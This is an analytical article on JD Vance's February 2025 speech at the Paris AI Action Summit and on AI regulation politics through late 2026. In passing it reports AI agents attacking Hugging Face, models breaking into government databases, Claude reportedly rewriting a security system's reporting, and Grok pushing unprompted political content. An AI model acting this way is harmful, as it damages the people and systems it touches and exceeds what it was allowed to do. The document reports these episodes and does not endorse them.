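# JD Vance's February 2025 speech on AI at the Paris AI Action Summit

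## The Paris summit and what Vance said there

On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, who had become vice president of the United States three weeks earlier, gave a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) at an international summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". By opportunity he meant the technology's economic, medical and military benefits. AI safety is the work and rules meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. In the speech, which lasted about fifteen minutes, he argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry, objected to European rules for American technology companies, and warned the governments in the room against technology deals with authoritarian states. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), an Associated Press report, called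 it his first major policy speech as vice president. The same day the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about sixty other countries and regional bodies endorsed.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The Paris meeting was the third in a series of international AI summits. The British government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It limited attendance to 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The main subject was the danger from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European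 Union agreed that such models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Even at this first summit, they also recommended that regulation be "pro-innovation and proportionate".

The next summit was held in Seoul in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, noted that the organisers had dropped "safety" from the name and added innovation and inclusion as core themes. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". A number of AI companies also signed safety commitments there. The Carnegie analysts thought that France, as the next host, would do better to focus on openness and innovation than on future risks, because many countries' greatest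 fear about AI was missing out on it.

France took much the same view. President Emmanuel Macron and his co-chair, the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, held the third meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed five themes: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety now came under "trust". Before the summit, Tech Policy Press quoted an interview in which Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, defended the change of name. She said that talk of safety tends to focus on the risks and so to hold people back.

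Much of the attention went to investment. France announced €109 billion in AI commitments, and Macron, promoting French nuclear power to data centre builders, changed Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug". Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", a remark Axios took as typical of the whole event in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told Axios that the energy was very different from that of the two earlier meetings. But Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, said that even modest projections had AI displacing many millions of workers within five years. Researchers discussed loss of human control at some of the roughly 100 side events, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists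 in the field, had just published the first International AI Safety Report with more than a hundred contributors. According to Caroli, these concerns were raised far from the main stage. By the time Vance spoke, the hosts had already moved the summit a good way from where it began.

### January 2025

Two things had happened in the weeks before the summit that shaped what Vance had to say.

US policy on AI had changed shortly before the summit. On 23 January, three days into his new term, President Trump signed an executive order on AI, a directive that binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the order's policy as to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this. He had already revoked Joe Biden's AI order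 of October 2023, and he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. The word "safe" appears once in the text, in the title of Biden's order. The text also refers to AI systems "free from ideological bias", a phrase Vance used in his speech nearly three weeks later.

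The other was a Chinese model, R1, which the company DeepSeek (2025) released on 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration. DeepSeek described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", then one of the strongest American systems, and let anyone download it, adapt it and sell products built on it. AI companies charge developers by the token, a fragment of a word, and OpenAI's prices were about 27 times DeepSeek's. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $15 for a million tokens of input and $60 for a million tokens of output, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19.

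For two years investors had bet that better AI would need ever more of the most advanced chips, but R1 suggested that a company could get comparable results with less. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips, fell by 17 per cent. The fall erased $589 billion of its value, a stock market record according to Fortune (2025). By then DeepSeek's app topped the iPhone charts in the United States and Britain. When Vance came to Paris two weeks later, he represented a government that had just made dominance in AI its official aim, while investors had begun to doubt how secure the American lead was.

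### The speech

Vance spoke on the second day, to the heads of state and government in the Grand Palais. It was his first address abroad as vice president. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), a verbatim transcript, gives its length as 930 seconds. He opened with a joke that when Macron had asked him at dinner the night before if he would like to speak, he had replied that he was there for the good company and free wine. After thanking Modi, he said that an earlier summit had taken its name from AI safety, but that his own subject was AI opportunity. He said meetings about new technology were often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that he had never come across a breakthrough that so clearly called for the opposite. He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse a very promising technology and "unfairly benefit incumbents" in the market.

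He then announced four points:

1. American AI would remain the "gold standard, worldwide", and the United States would be the partner of choice for foreign governments and businesses.
2. Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said he liked to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations.
3. AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
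4. The administration would keep to a "pro-worker growth path", so that AI created jobs in the United States.

He immediately followed the last of these with a prediction that AI "will never replace human beings". He thought AI industry leaders who talked about replacing workers missed the point.

The body of the speech loosely follows the four points. On American leadership, Vance said that the United States had every layer of the AI stack, from advanced chip design through algorithms to finished applications. He said the administration would ensure that the most powerful systems "are built in the US with American designed and manufactured chips". But he said America also wanted to work with everyone present, "with the spirit of openness and collaboration", and that the trust this required depended on international rules that foster the technology instead of strangling it. He asked "our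 European friends, in particular" to look at AI with optimism instead of trepidation.

Vance then said that the American lead in AI was "no accident", because an open regulatory environment had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He expected the world to spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, with more than half probably going to the United States. He said his administration would not "snuff out the startups and the grad students" behind some of the most original applications, and that "big tech" and "little tech" would compete on equal terms under its laws. He also said the action plan that Trump had ordered in January would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, because the possible harm is serious. Vance invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your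 nations".

Vance's tone hardened about five minutes into the speech. He said the administration was troubled by reports that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. "America cannot and will not accept that," he said, calling it a terrible mistake for those countries as well. He named two European laws as examples of burdens the companies already faced. One, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and with wider risks that arise from their services. Vance described it as a set of massive regulations about taking down content and policing "so-called misinformation". He accepted that governments should protect children from predators on the internet, but said it was quite different to keep adults from "an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation".

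The other law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and use personal data. Vance said small firms faced either endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, so some had chosen to "simply block EU users". He did not mention the EU AI Act, the European law that deals with AI directly. The EU adopted it in 2024 as the first comprehensive law of its kind. It bases companies' duties on the risk of the system and has separate duties for general-purpose models.

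Vance turned next to energy. AI needed reliable electricity and good chips, he said, yet too many friendly countries were losing their industry and "chasing reliable power out of their nations". In this part of the speech he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by those who built power plants and chip factories. He was most excited by AI's grounding in the physical economy, in people who work with their hands and in doctors and nurses whose data would make better treatment possible. For twenty years, he said, people had pictured innovation as engineers at screens, working in "the world of bits", but AI would mainly depend on and transform "the world of atoms". He compared the prospect to the steam engine and to Bessemer steel, the nineteenth-century process that made steel cheap, and said that overregulation would prevent it.

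He added that the same would be true of a market in the hands of "massive players" who used AI to censor or control what people think. He said those calling most aggressively for regulation were very often companies with an established advantage. When such a company asks for safety rules, he argued, political leaders should ask whether those rules are for the people or for "the benefit of the incumbent".

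Vance complained that governments, businesses and nonprofit organisations had used AI to push "downright ahistorical social agendas". He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American infantrymen of the First World War as women. He said that people laughed at this now but that there was a lesson in it, and he promised that AI systems developed in America would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

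About ten minutes into the speech, Vance turned to authoritarian regimes. He said "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI software "to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and some regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. The administration would block such efforts, "full stop", he said. It would protect American AI and chips from theft and work with allies to close the routes by which adversaries might get dangerous capabilities. He told the other delegations that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term". He reminded them of the cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G network equipment that authoritarian states had exported, and said that such a deal meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to seize its information infrastructure. If an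 offer looked too good to be true, they should remember a Silicon Valley saying: "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". He did not name China or any other country, but most listeners must have understood that he meant China so soon after DeepSeek's release. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, remarked that he had criticised Beijing without naming it.

Vance's fourth and final point was about workers. He said the administration refused to see AI as a technology that would "inevitably automate away our labor force". Nearly all of its most immediate uses, from law to medicine to manufacturing, involved "supplementing, not replacing" what people do, he said, and he expected workers to get higher wages and better benefits. He said that a workforce skilled in AI, together with a "worker first approach to immigration", would draw back businesses that had moved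 jobs abroad, and that schools would teach students to manage and supervise AI tools. He promised American workers "a seat at the table" in all major federal policy decisions.

Vance ended with a story about a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French nobleman who fought for the Americans in their war of independence. He had held it the day before, while sightseeing with his three children. Weapons like that one, he said, are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He compared them to AI and said that if countries took the wrong approach to things that people might think of as dangerous, and held themselves back, they would change not only their GDP or the stock market but also the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

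Vance did not qualify his remarks about safety until about half a minute before the end. He said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters", and the focus now had to be on the chance to "catch lightning in a bottle". He hoped that everyone in the room felt the same. Vance left before the next speaker, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, began.

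## The argument that safety regulation would hold AI back

Vance's case against regulation mixed several kinds of rules. AI safety rules deal with what a model might do or help someone do. For example, they might require a developer to test whether its model can help criminals break into computer systems. The DSA covers online content, and the GDPR covers personal data. Vance promised to keep American AI and chips from adversaries, which requires security measures that also restrict what companies may do and whom they may sell to. He firmly supported those measures and opposed the two European laws. He spoke dismissively of safety but named no AI safety law.

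An argument against one kind of regulation does not necessarily apply to the others. Someone can think that governments should not police misinformation and still want developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The speech contains four arguments that could count against safety rules in particular.

### A young industry

According to Roll Call's transcript, Vance said that a new industrial revolution would "never come to pass" if overregulation deterred innovators from "taking the risks necessary to advance the ball". The premises of the argument are that AI could change the economy as much as steam did, that this will happen only if people take risks on unproven ideas, and that heavy regulation discourages them from doing so. The conclusion is that governments should not regulate AI heavily, at least while the industry is young.

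The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the speech. It praised Vance for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technology without first asking the government. It called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based", because his policy documents treated AI mainly as a source of danger. R Street has a point that some of the harm regulation does is hard to see. People notice when a bad product hurts someone, but nobody can count the useful products that a rule prevented.

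The argument's weak spot is that Vance did not say in Paris how to tell when regulation is "excessive", and nobody favours excessive regulation. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan and requiring them to get a licence before training a model are both regulation, but they would affect a start-up very differently. The DSA and the GDPR might show that complicated rules burden small firms in general, but not that AI safety rules do.

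The comparison with steam can also support either side. American steamboats had been in commercial service for three decades when Congress first passed a safety law for them in 1838, after boiler explosions had killed many passengers. It passed a stricter one in 1852, and neither law ended the age of steam. Vance's supporters could reply that Congress waited until it knew what the harm was, which is roughly what they want for AI. Whether waiting is wise depends on how bad the first serious accident could be. A boiler explosion could sink one boat. The governments at Bletchley Park thought frontier models might do catastrophic harm, and Vance did not say why he thought they were wrong. If they were right, waiting for proof could be very dangerous.

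Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Richards (2025) called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" but did not ask for an industry without rules. The Chamber wanted new rules to depend on the level of risk and to rely mainly on existing law. It opposed a single law covering every use of AI, and it opposed American states passing their own laws. Richards named Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia as states where legislators were proposing European-style rules, and wanted Congress to set one national strategy instead.

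### Who gains from safety rules

Vance noted that large AI companies have asked for safety rules, and he argued that politicians should be suspicious when they do. Rules cost money to follow, and large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, so the rules may protect large companies from competition. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

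He returned to this in September 2026, when the companies' requests had become much more urgent. In July a swarm of AI agents built on OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should slow, and he and Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight, according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

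Two days after Amodei's essay, Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, noted that he did not name any company or explain what he thought they hoped to gain. In the same exchange, he said that the administration was concerned about the risks and wanted to "regulate smartly". He soon also complained that the labs were asking for rules against dangers they were themselves creating, a point reflected in the headline of Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). This charge of hypocrisy does not settle whether the rules are needed, and if a company really is building something dangerous, that would normally be a reason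 to regulate it.

The suspicion about incumbents is easier to test, because some states have passed safety laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Its heaviest duties also apply to developers with revenue above $500 million.

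These laws do little to protect incumbents from small rivals, because the start-ups and graduate students Vance wanted to protect are far below the threshold and the costs fall on the large companies. Small firms could still suffer indirectly, but this is a much smaller concern than the one Vance raised. They often build on the large companies' models, so they may pay more or wait longer for them. If every state had a different law, complying would also be a nuisance for firms that grew past the threshold.

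The companies' conduct fits his account only in part. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill on catastrophic risks, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave money to a political fund that then campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. The industry was similarly split in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for oversight, while the heads of two other incumbents, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, played down the danger (Kinnard et al., *'We can't stifle it'*, Associated Press, 2026).

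Trump and Vance differed on why companies would want regulation. Vance suspected that the companies calling for it would profit from it. On the day of Vance's "Trojan horse" remark, Trump asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy.

He does have some support from smaller firms. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that venture capitalists and AI founders at a San Francisco industry week in October 2026 were delighted with the administration's hands-off approach. And some proposals give more reason for suspicion than the state laws do. In September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would have required frontier developers to give a new federal safety board access to their models at least 45 days before release. A rich company can bear that delay more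 easily than a new one. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked the bill, saying it gave the board too much authority.

The question of who benefits also applies to having no rules. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of the bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety before their share price. Vance's advice in Paris to ask whether a rule serves the public or the incumbent is good, but following it requires reading the rule. The two state laws do fairly well on that test.

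### Why America leads

Vance's claim that American companies' lead in AI was "no accident" also serves as an argument against regulation. The United States has had few rules for AI, and if that produced the lead, new safety rules would put it at risk.

The United States has other advantages that could explain much of its lead in AI. Its universities and companies attract researchers from around the world, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train their models. It also has far more private investment in AI, which Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put at $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Britain had no general AI law either, and it did not catch up. China has required providers of public chatbots to follow its rules on generative AI since 2023, but DeepSeek still came close to the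 American leaders. The EU AI Act cannot explain Europe's position in February 2025, since its duties for general-purpose models began only that August.

R Street replied that Europe's trouble began long before the AI Act. It blamed "many layers of restrictive policies" imposed on digital companies over a quarter of a century for discouraging innovation and investment. On this view, America has more capital partly because its rules are lighter, since investors go where they expect less interference. That is plausible, and it means that capital and regulation cannot simply be treated as rival explanations. But the argument concerns digital regulation as a whole, and does not show that a duty to test frontier models would have made America lose its lead.

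Vance spoke of about $700 billion in worldwide AI spending in 2028, a forecast that turned out to be much too low. In September 2025 the research firm Gartner, in *Gartner Says Worldwide AI Spending Will Total $1.5 Trillion in 2025*, already estimated twice as much for 2025, though its very broad count included phones and computers with AI features. Even by a narrower measure, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned roughly $650 billion in capital spending for 2026 early that year, mostly for data centres and the equipment inside them.

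Vance was right to expect a boom and, if anything, he underestimated it. But the boom continued after the EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 came into force, which makes it hard to believe that every safety rule would kill the industry. Both sets of rules are fairly mild, so we cannot infer from the figures what a strict licensing system would have done.

### Focus

The last of the four arguments comes from Vance's closing remark that "focus matters". Governments have limited time and attention, and what they give to safety they cannot give to power plants and chip factories. The chance to build a new industry may not last long, so on this argument safety should wait, even if some of the concerns are real.

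This argument is more modest than the other three. R Street and the Chamber both thought the correction was overdue, and R Street complained that groups at the earlier summits had wanted to slow or even pause AI. Richards noted that other countries were changing their approach too, such as Britain, which had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Safety work does sometimes cause delays. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Altman said in a television interview that the company was "pacing our progress". Earlier that month he had written that pacing was "well worth this cost", acknowledging that it had a downside.

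The usual reply is that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust, so safety is part of the opportunity. The Seoul declaration had similarly called safety and innovation related goals, and Macron argued in Paris that rules help create trust. By September 2026, some evidence supported this reply. Roll Call wrote that the public was growing more sceptical of AI as news of models breaking into government databases became more common. Communities across the United States, both Republican and Democratic, were opposing new data centres. Trump said that AI executives had agreed to win them over with more money for local schools or steps to reduce energy costs. Those promises suggest that much of the opposition is about local costs, so it is only weak evidence about safety, but it does show that public distrust can slow the building that Vance wanted.

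Safety work also probably doesn't take attention away from building, because the engineers who build a power plant are not the people who test a model for dangerous abilities, and a government can employ both.

Several well-known critics of what happened in Paris objected to the summit rather than to Vance. In a statement on the day of the speech, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency about the risks, but did not mention Vance. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, also complained that the summit neglected safety. The French hosts had moved safety to the margins before Vance arrived, so these complaints would have been much the same without him. Criticism of Vance himself was easier to find in 2026. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*,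 dismissed his stance as a "half-skeptical act" but said it could be a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

### Will AI replace workers?

Vance's assurance that AI "will never replace human beings" supports all four arguments, because workers need less protection from AI if it mostly helps them. The Chamber repeated the assurance with approval and said AI was already helping smaller companies hire.

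Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on Vance's claim that AI supplements work instead of replacing it. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Vance has been right so far in that AI has not replaced workers generally, but his claim looks less secure for young people starting out in exposed jobs. His word "never" makes the claim a prediction about all future AI, which no employment study can confirm.

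### From Paris to September 2026

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, the action plan that Vance had promised. It quotes his Paris warning against restricting AI. It tells federal agencies to look for regulations that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend some of their AI funding. But it pays more attention to safety than the speech did. It calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and it asks a government centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most of this is voluntary for the companies.

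On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, with Vance present. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and included the statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

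He also said more about danger than he had in Paris. He dismissed the fear of a Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, saying "that's just not gonna happen". But IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reported that he called cyber capability "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models so far, because they help hackers break into systems. Cybersecurity was one of the two dangers that most worried the governments at Bletchley Park three years earlier.

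He proposed giving companies better defensive tools and relying on competition and existing product liability law, which lets people sue over products that harm them. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, and build from there if it fails. He added that regulation "can actually make us safer" and can go together with innovation, but only if it is careful and deliberate.

This partly answers the question of which rules are excessive, which he had left open in Paris. He now had an order in which to try remedies, and he accepted that a good safety rule could exist. But each of his preferred remedies has an obvious limit. Liability mostly works after someone has been hurt, and it does little if the damage is more than any company could pay. Competition rewards companies for making safer products when customers can judge safety, but it also rewards them for releasing a model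 before their rivals do. Altman had warned about this two weeks earlier, writing that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

Vance still did not advocate regulation. By 2 October he had compared the excitement over AI and the attempts to regulate it to the authorities' response to the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. Many Republicans regard that response as a costly overreaction.

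## The warnings to Europe and about China

Vance's case against regulation could apply to any government, but he also gave two more specific warnings. He told the Europeans to stop burdening American technology companies, and he told everyone at the summit not to rely on technology from authoritarian states. These warnings rest on different evidence, and someone can accept one without the other.

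### What the European laws require

Vance complained that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) polices opinion. The law has no list of forbidden speech of its own and treats content as illegal if it breaks another EU law or the law of a member state. Platforms must deal with reports of such content, and when they remove a post, they must tell the user why and allow an appeal. No article requires a platform to take down a lawful post because it is false.

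Still, Vance's worry has some basis. European countries ban some speech that the American constitution protects, such as Holocaust denial in Germany. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce wider risks from their services, including risks to elections and public debate. They must protect freedom of expression too, but a company that could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover may remove too much. Officials can also put pressure on companies. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner in charge of the DSA, wrote to Musk, who owns the platform, and reminded him of his duties concerning harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not agreed the timing with its president, Ursula von der Leyen.

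According to Roll Call, Vance also said that American innovators "of all sizes" knew what such rules were like. This is mostly wrong for the DSA. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt from most of the duties on platforms, and the heaviest duties apply only to the largest services, some of which are Chinese or European.

His complaint about the GDPR is better founded. The law applies to organisations anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a tiny firm could in theory be fined €20 million. But regulators must keep fines proportionate, and the largest have been imposed on very large companies, such as Meta, which was fined €1.2 billion in 2023. For small firms the cost of compliance is probably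 the bigger problem, because they need much of the same legal advice as large ones and have less revenue to pay for it.

Economists have found effects of GDPR roughly like those Vance described. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of apps left Google's app store after GDPR took effect, and the arrival of new ones fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that a week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics for EU visitors, and were more likely to drop small suppliers. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. Neither study measures what people gained in privacy, and some of the lost apps may have had little value.

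Some American businesses did block European users, as Vance said. The Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune did so in May 2018, though neither was a small firm.

None of this explains why America "cannot and will not accept" tighter rules. The EU requires foreign companies that serve its residents to follow its law, and so does the United States. In 2024 Congress told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Vance could reasonably object to a law that singled out American firms or cost them far more than it was worth, but he claimed something closer to a veto. He had some leverage. Adamson and Madhani noted that he had suggested rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on X. Three days after Paris, at a security conference in Munich, he accused European governments of retreating from free speech.

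### AI without "ideological bias"

Vance's promise of unbiased AI came from the same concern about who controls what people read. He described governments using the DSA to press platforms to hide opinions, and large companies building their own opinions into AI. His answer to both was that "we can trust our people to think" and to debate in an open marketplace of ideas. There is a decent argument for worrying more about chatbots than about search engines, because a search engine offers a page of competing links, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer and the user may never learn what it left out.

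The pictures of a black George Washington are a less simple example than Vance suggested. Google's Gemini model produced such images in February 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It was trying to correct another kind of bias, which Narendra Modi described in Paris that same morning. According to the text on the Indian prime minister's website, PMIndia, Modi said that an app asked to draw someone writing with the left hand would most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handers dominate the training data. Since a model left alone keeps the bias in its data and a correction may add another, somebody has to decide what counts as "free from ideological bias".

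The administration first tried to decide this in July 2025, when Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles. The models must be truthful, including about what is uncertain, and neutral, which means that developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order is much narrower than Vance's promise, which covered all AI systems developed in America. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and companies can still sell slanted chatbots to anyone but the federal government. The order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, which many people would regard as a political judgment.

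On 1 December 2026, in a speech at Samford University in Alabama after the Republicans' heavy losses in the midterm elections, Vance said that the creators of "virtually every powerful SI model" were extremely secular and progressive, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk". (SI is short for superintelligence, the term Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to use instead of AI.) Vance said these people would embed their worldview in every answer unless they were accountable to the American people. While everyone worried about a robot taking their job, he said, "the robot is trying to take away our right to free speech". As an example, he said that Anthropic's model Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular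 views* (2026).

There is some evidence for the slant. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall of Stanford and Dartmouth asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to political questions. Respondents saw most of the models as leaning left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the slant, which makes it a real defect but not obviously a deliberate one.

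The argument that slanted AI threatens free speech is weaker. The constitutional right to free speech protects Americans from their government, and a chatbot with progressive opinions does not stop anyone from speaking. Even in Vance's telling, the Claude story is about what a security system reports. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objected that the one developer Vance excused was the one who had been caught pushing his own politics. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. If the accountability Vance wants means that officials judge which answers are acceptable, it would also be close to what he accuses the EU of doing.

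### The answers in Paris

European leaders were already moving toward lighter regulation when Vance spoke. On 10 February, the day before his speech, Macron told the summit, "We will simplify." He said Europe had to resynchronise with the rest of the world, and promised data centres and AI products special, simplified rules like those that had allowed France to rebuild Notre-Dame quickly after the fire. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, promised the same day to cut red tape, according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. Brian Chen of Data & Society, an American research group, worried that pressure from the United States and elsewhere would weaken the AI Act.

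Macron thought AI still needed rules, even if they were simplified. Shortly after Vance's speech, he told the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," and called for more international governance, citing public trust. Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025) described this as an apparent rebuff to Vance.

Von der Leyen made a more practical case. She said the AI Act gave 450 million people "one single set of safety rules" in place of 27 national ones, and that safety was in the interest of business. The US Chamber of Commerce used much the same argument against separate state laws in America. Von der Leyen then conceded part of Vance's point, saying "We have to cut red tape. And we will," according to the Commission's text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). Fortune's headline for Adamson and Madhani's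 report attributed this line to Vance, but the report itself attributes it to von der Leyen, and the line does not appear in the transcript of Vance's speech.

Modi, who spoke before Vance, called for a collective global effort on "governance and standards" to address risks and build trust. He said governance was also about promoting innovation and ensuring access for poorer countries, which lack computing power, data and money. Vance thanked Modi for a point about work, apparently his remark that technology changes jobs and creates new ones, but did not respond to his call for standards.

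Some observers found the similarities between Brussels and Washington more striking than their quarrel. In *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*, Bortoletto (2025) thought Brussels appeared to align with Washington. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, saw the emphasis on competition as a significant change from policymaking that had focused on safety (*AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, 2025). The main remaining disagreement was whether Europe would simplify its rules for its own reasons or because America demanded it.

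### What Europe did next

On the day of the speech, the European Commission adopted a work programme that included plans to withdraw a proposed law on AI liability. The Commission must have prepared the document beforehand, though the timing makes the withdrawal look like a concession. Virkkunen denied that American pressure was behind the decision.

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt more small and medium-sized companies from some of the GDPR's record-keeping requirements. In November it proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

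Europe later loosened some of its rules, as Vance had asked, but he probably had little to do with it. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had told the European Commission in September 2024 that complicated regulation was holding European technology back. On 29 January 2025, the Commission presented its Competitiveness Compass, a plan that made simplification a priority. The AI Act was delayed partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply with it were not ready. American policy may well have added to the pressure to loosen the rules, since Trump's repeal of Biden's AI rules made European companies more anxious about falling behind. But that pressure existed before the speech and would have continued without it.

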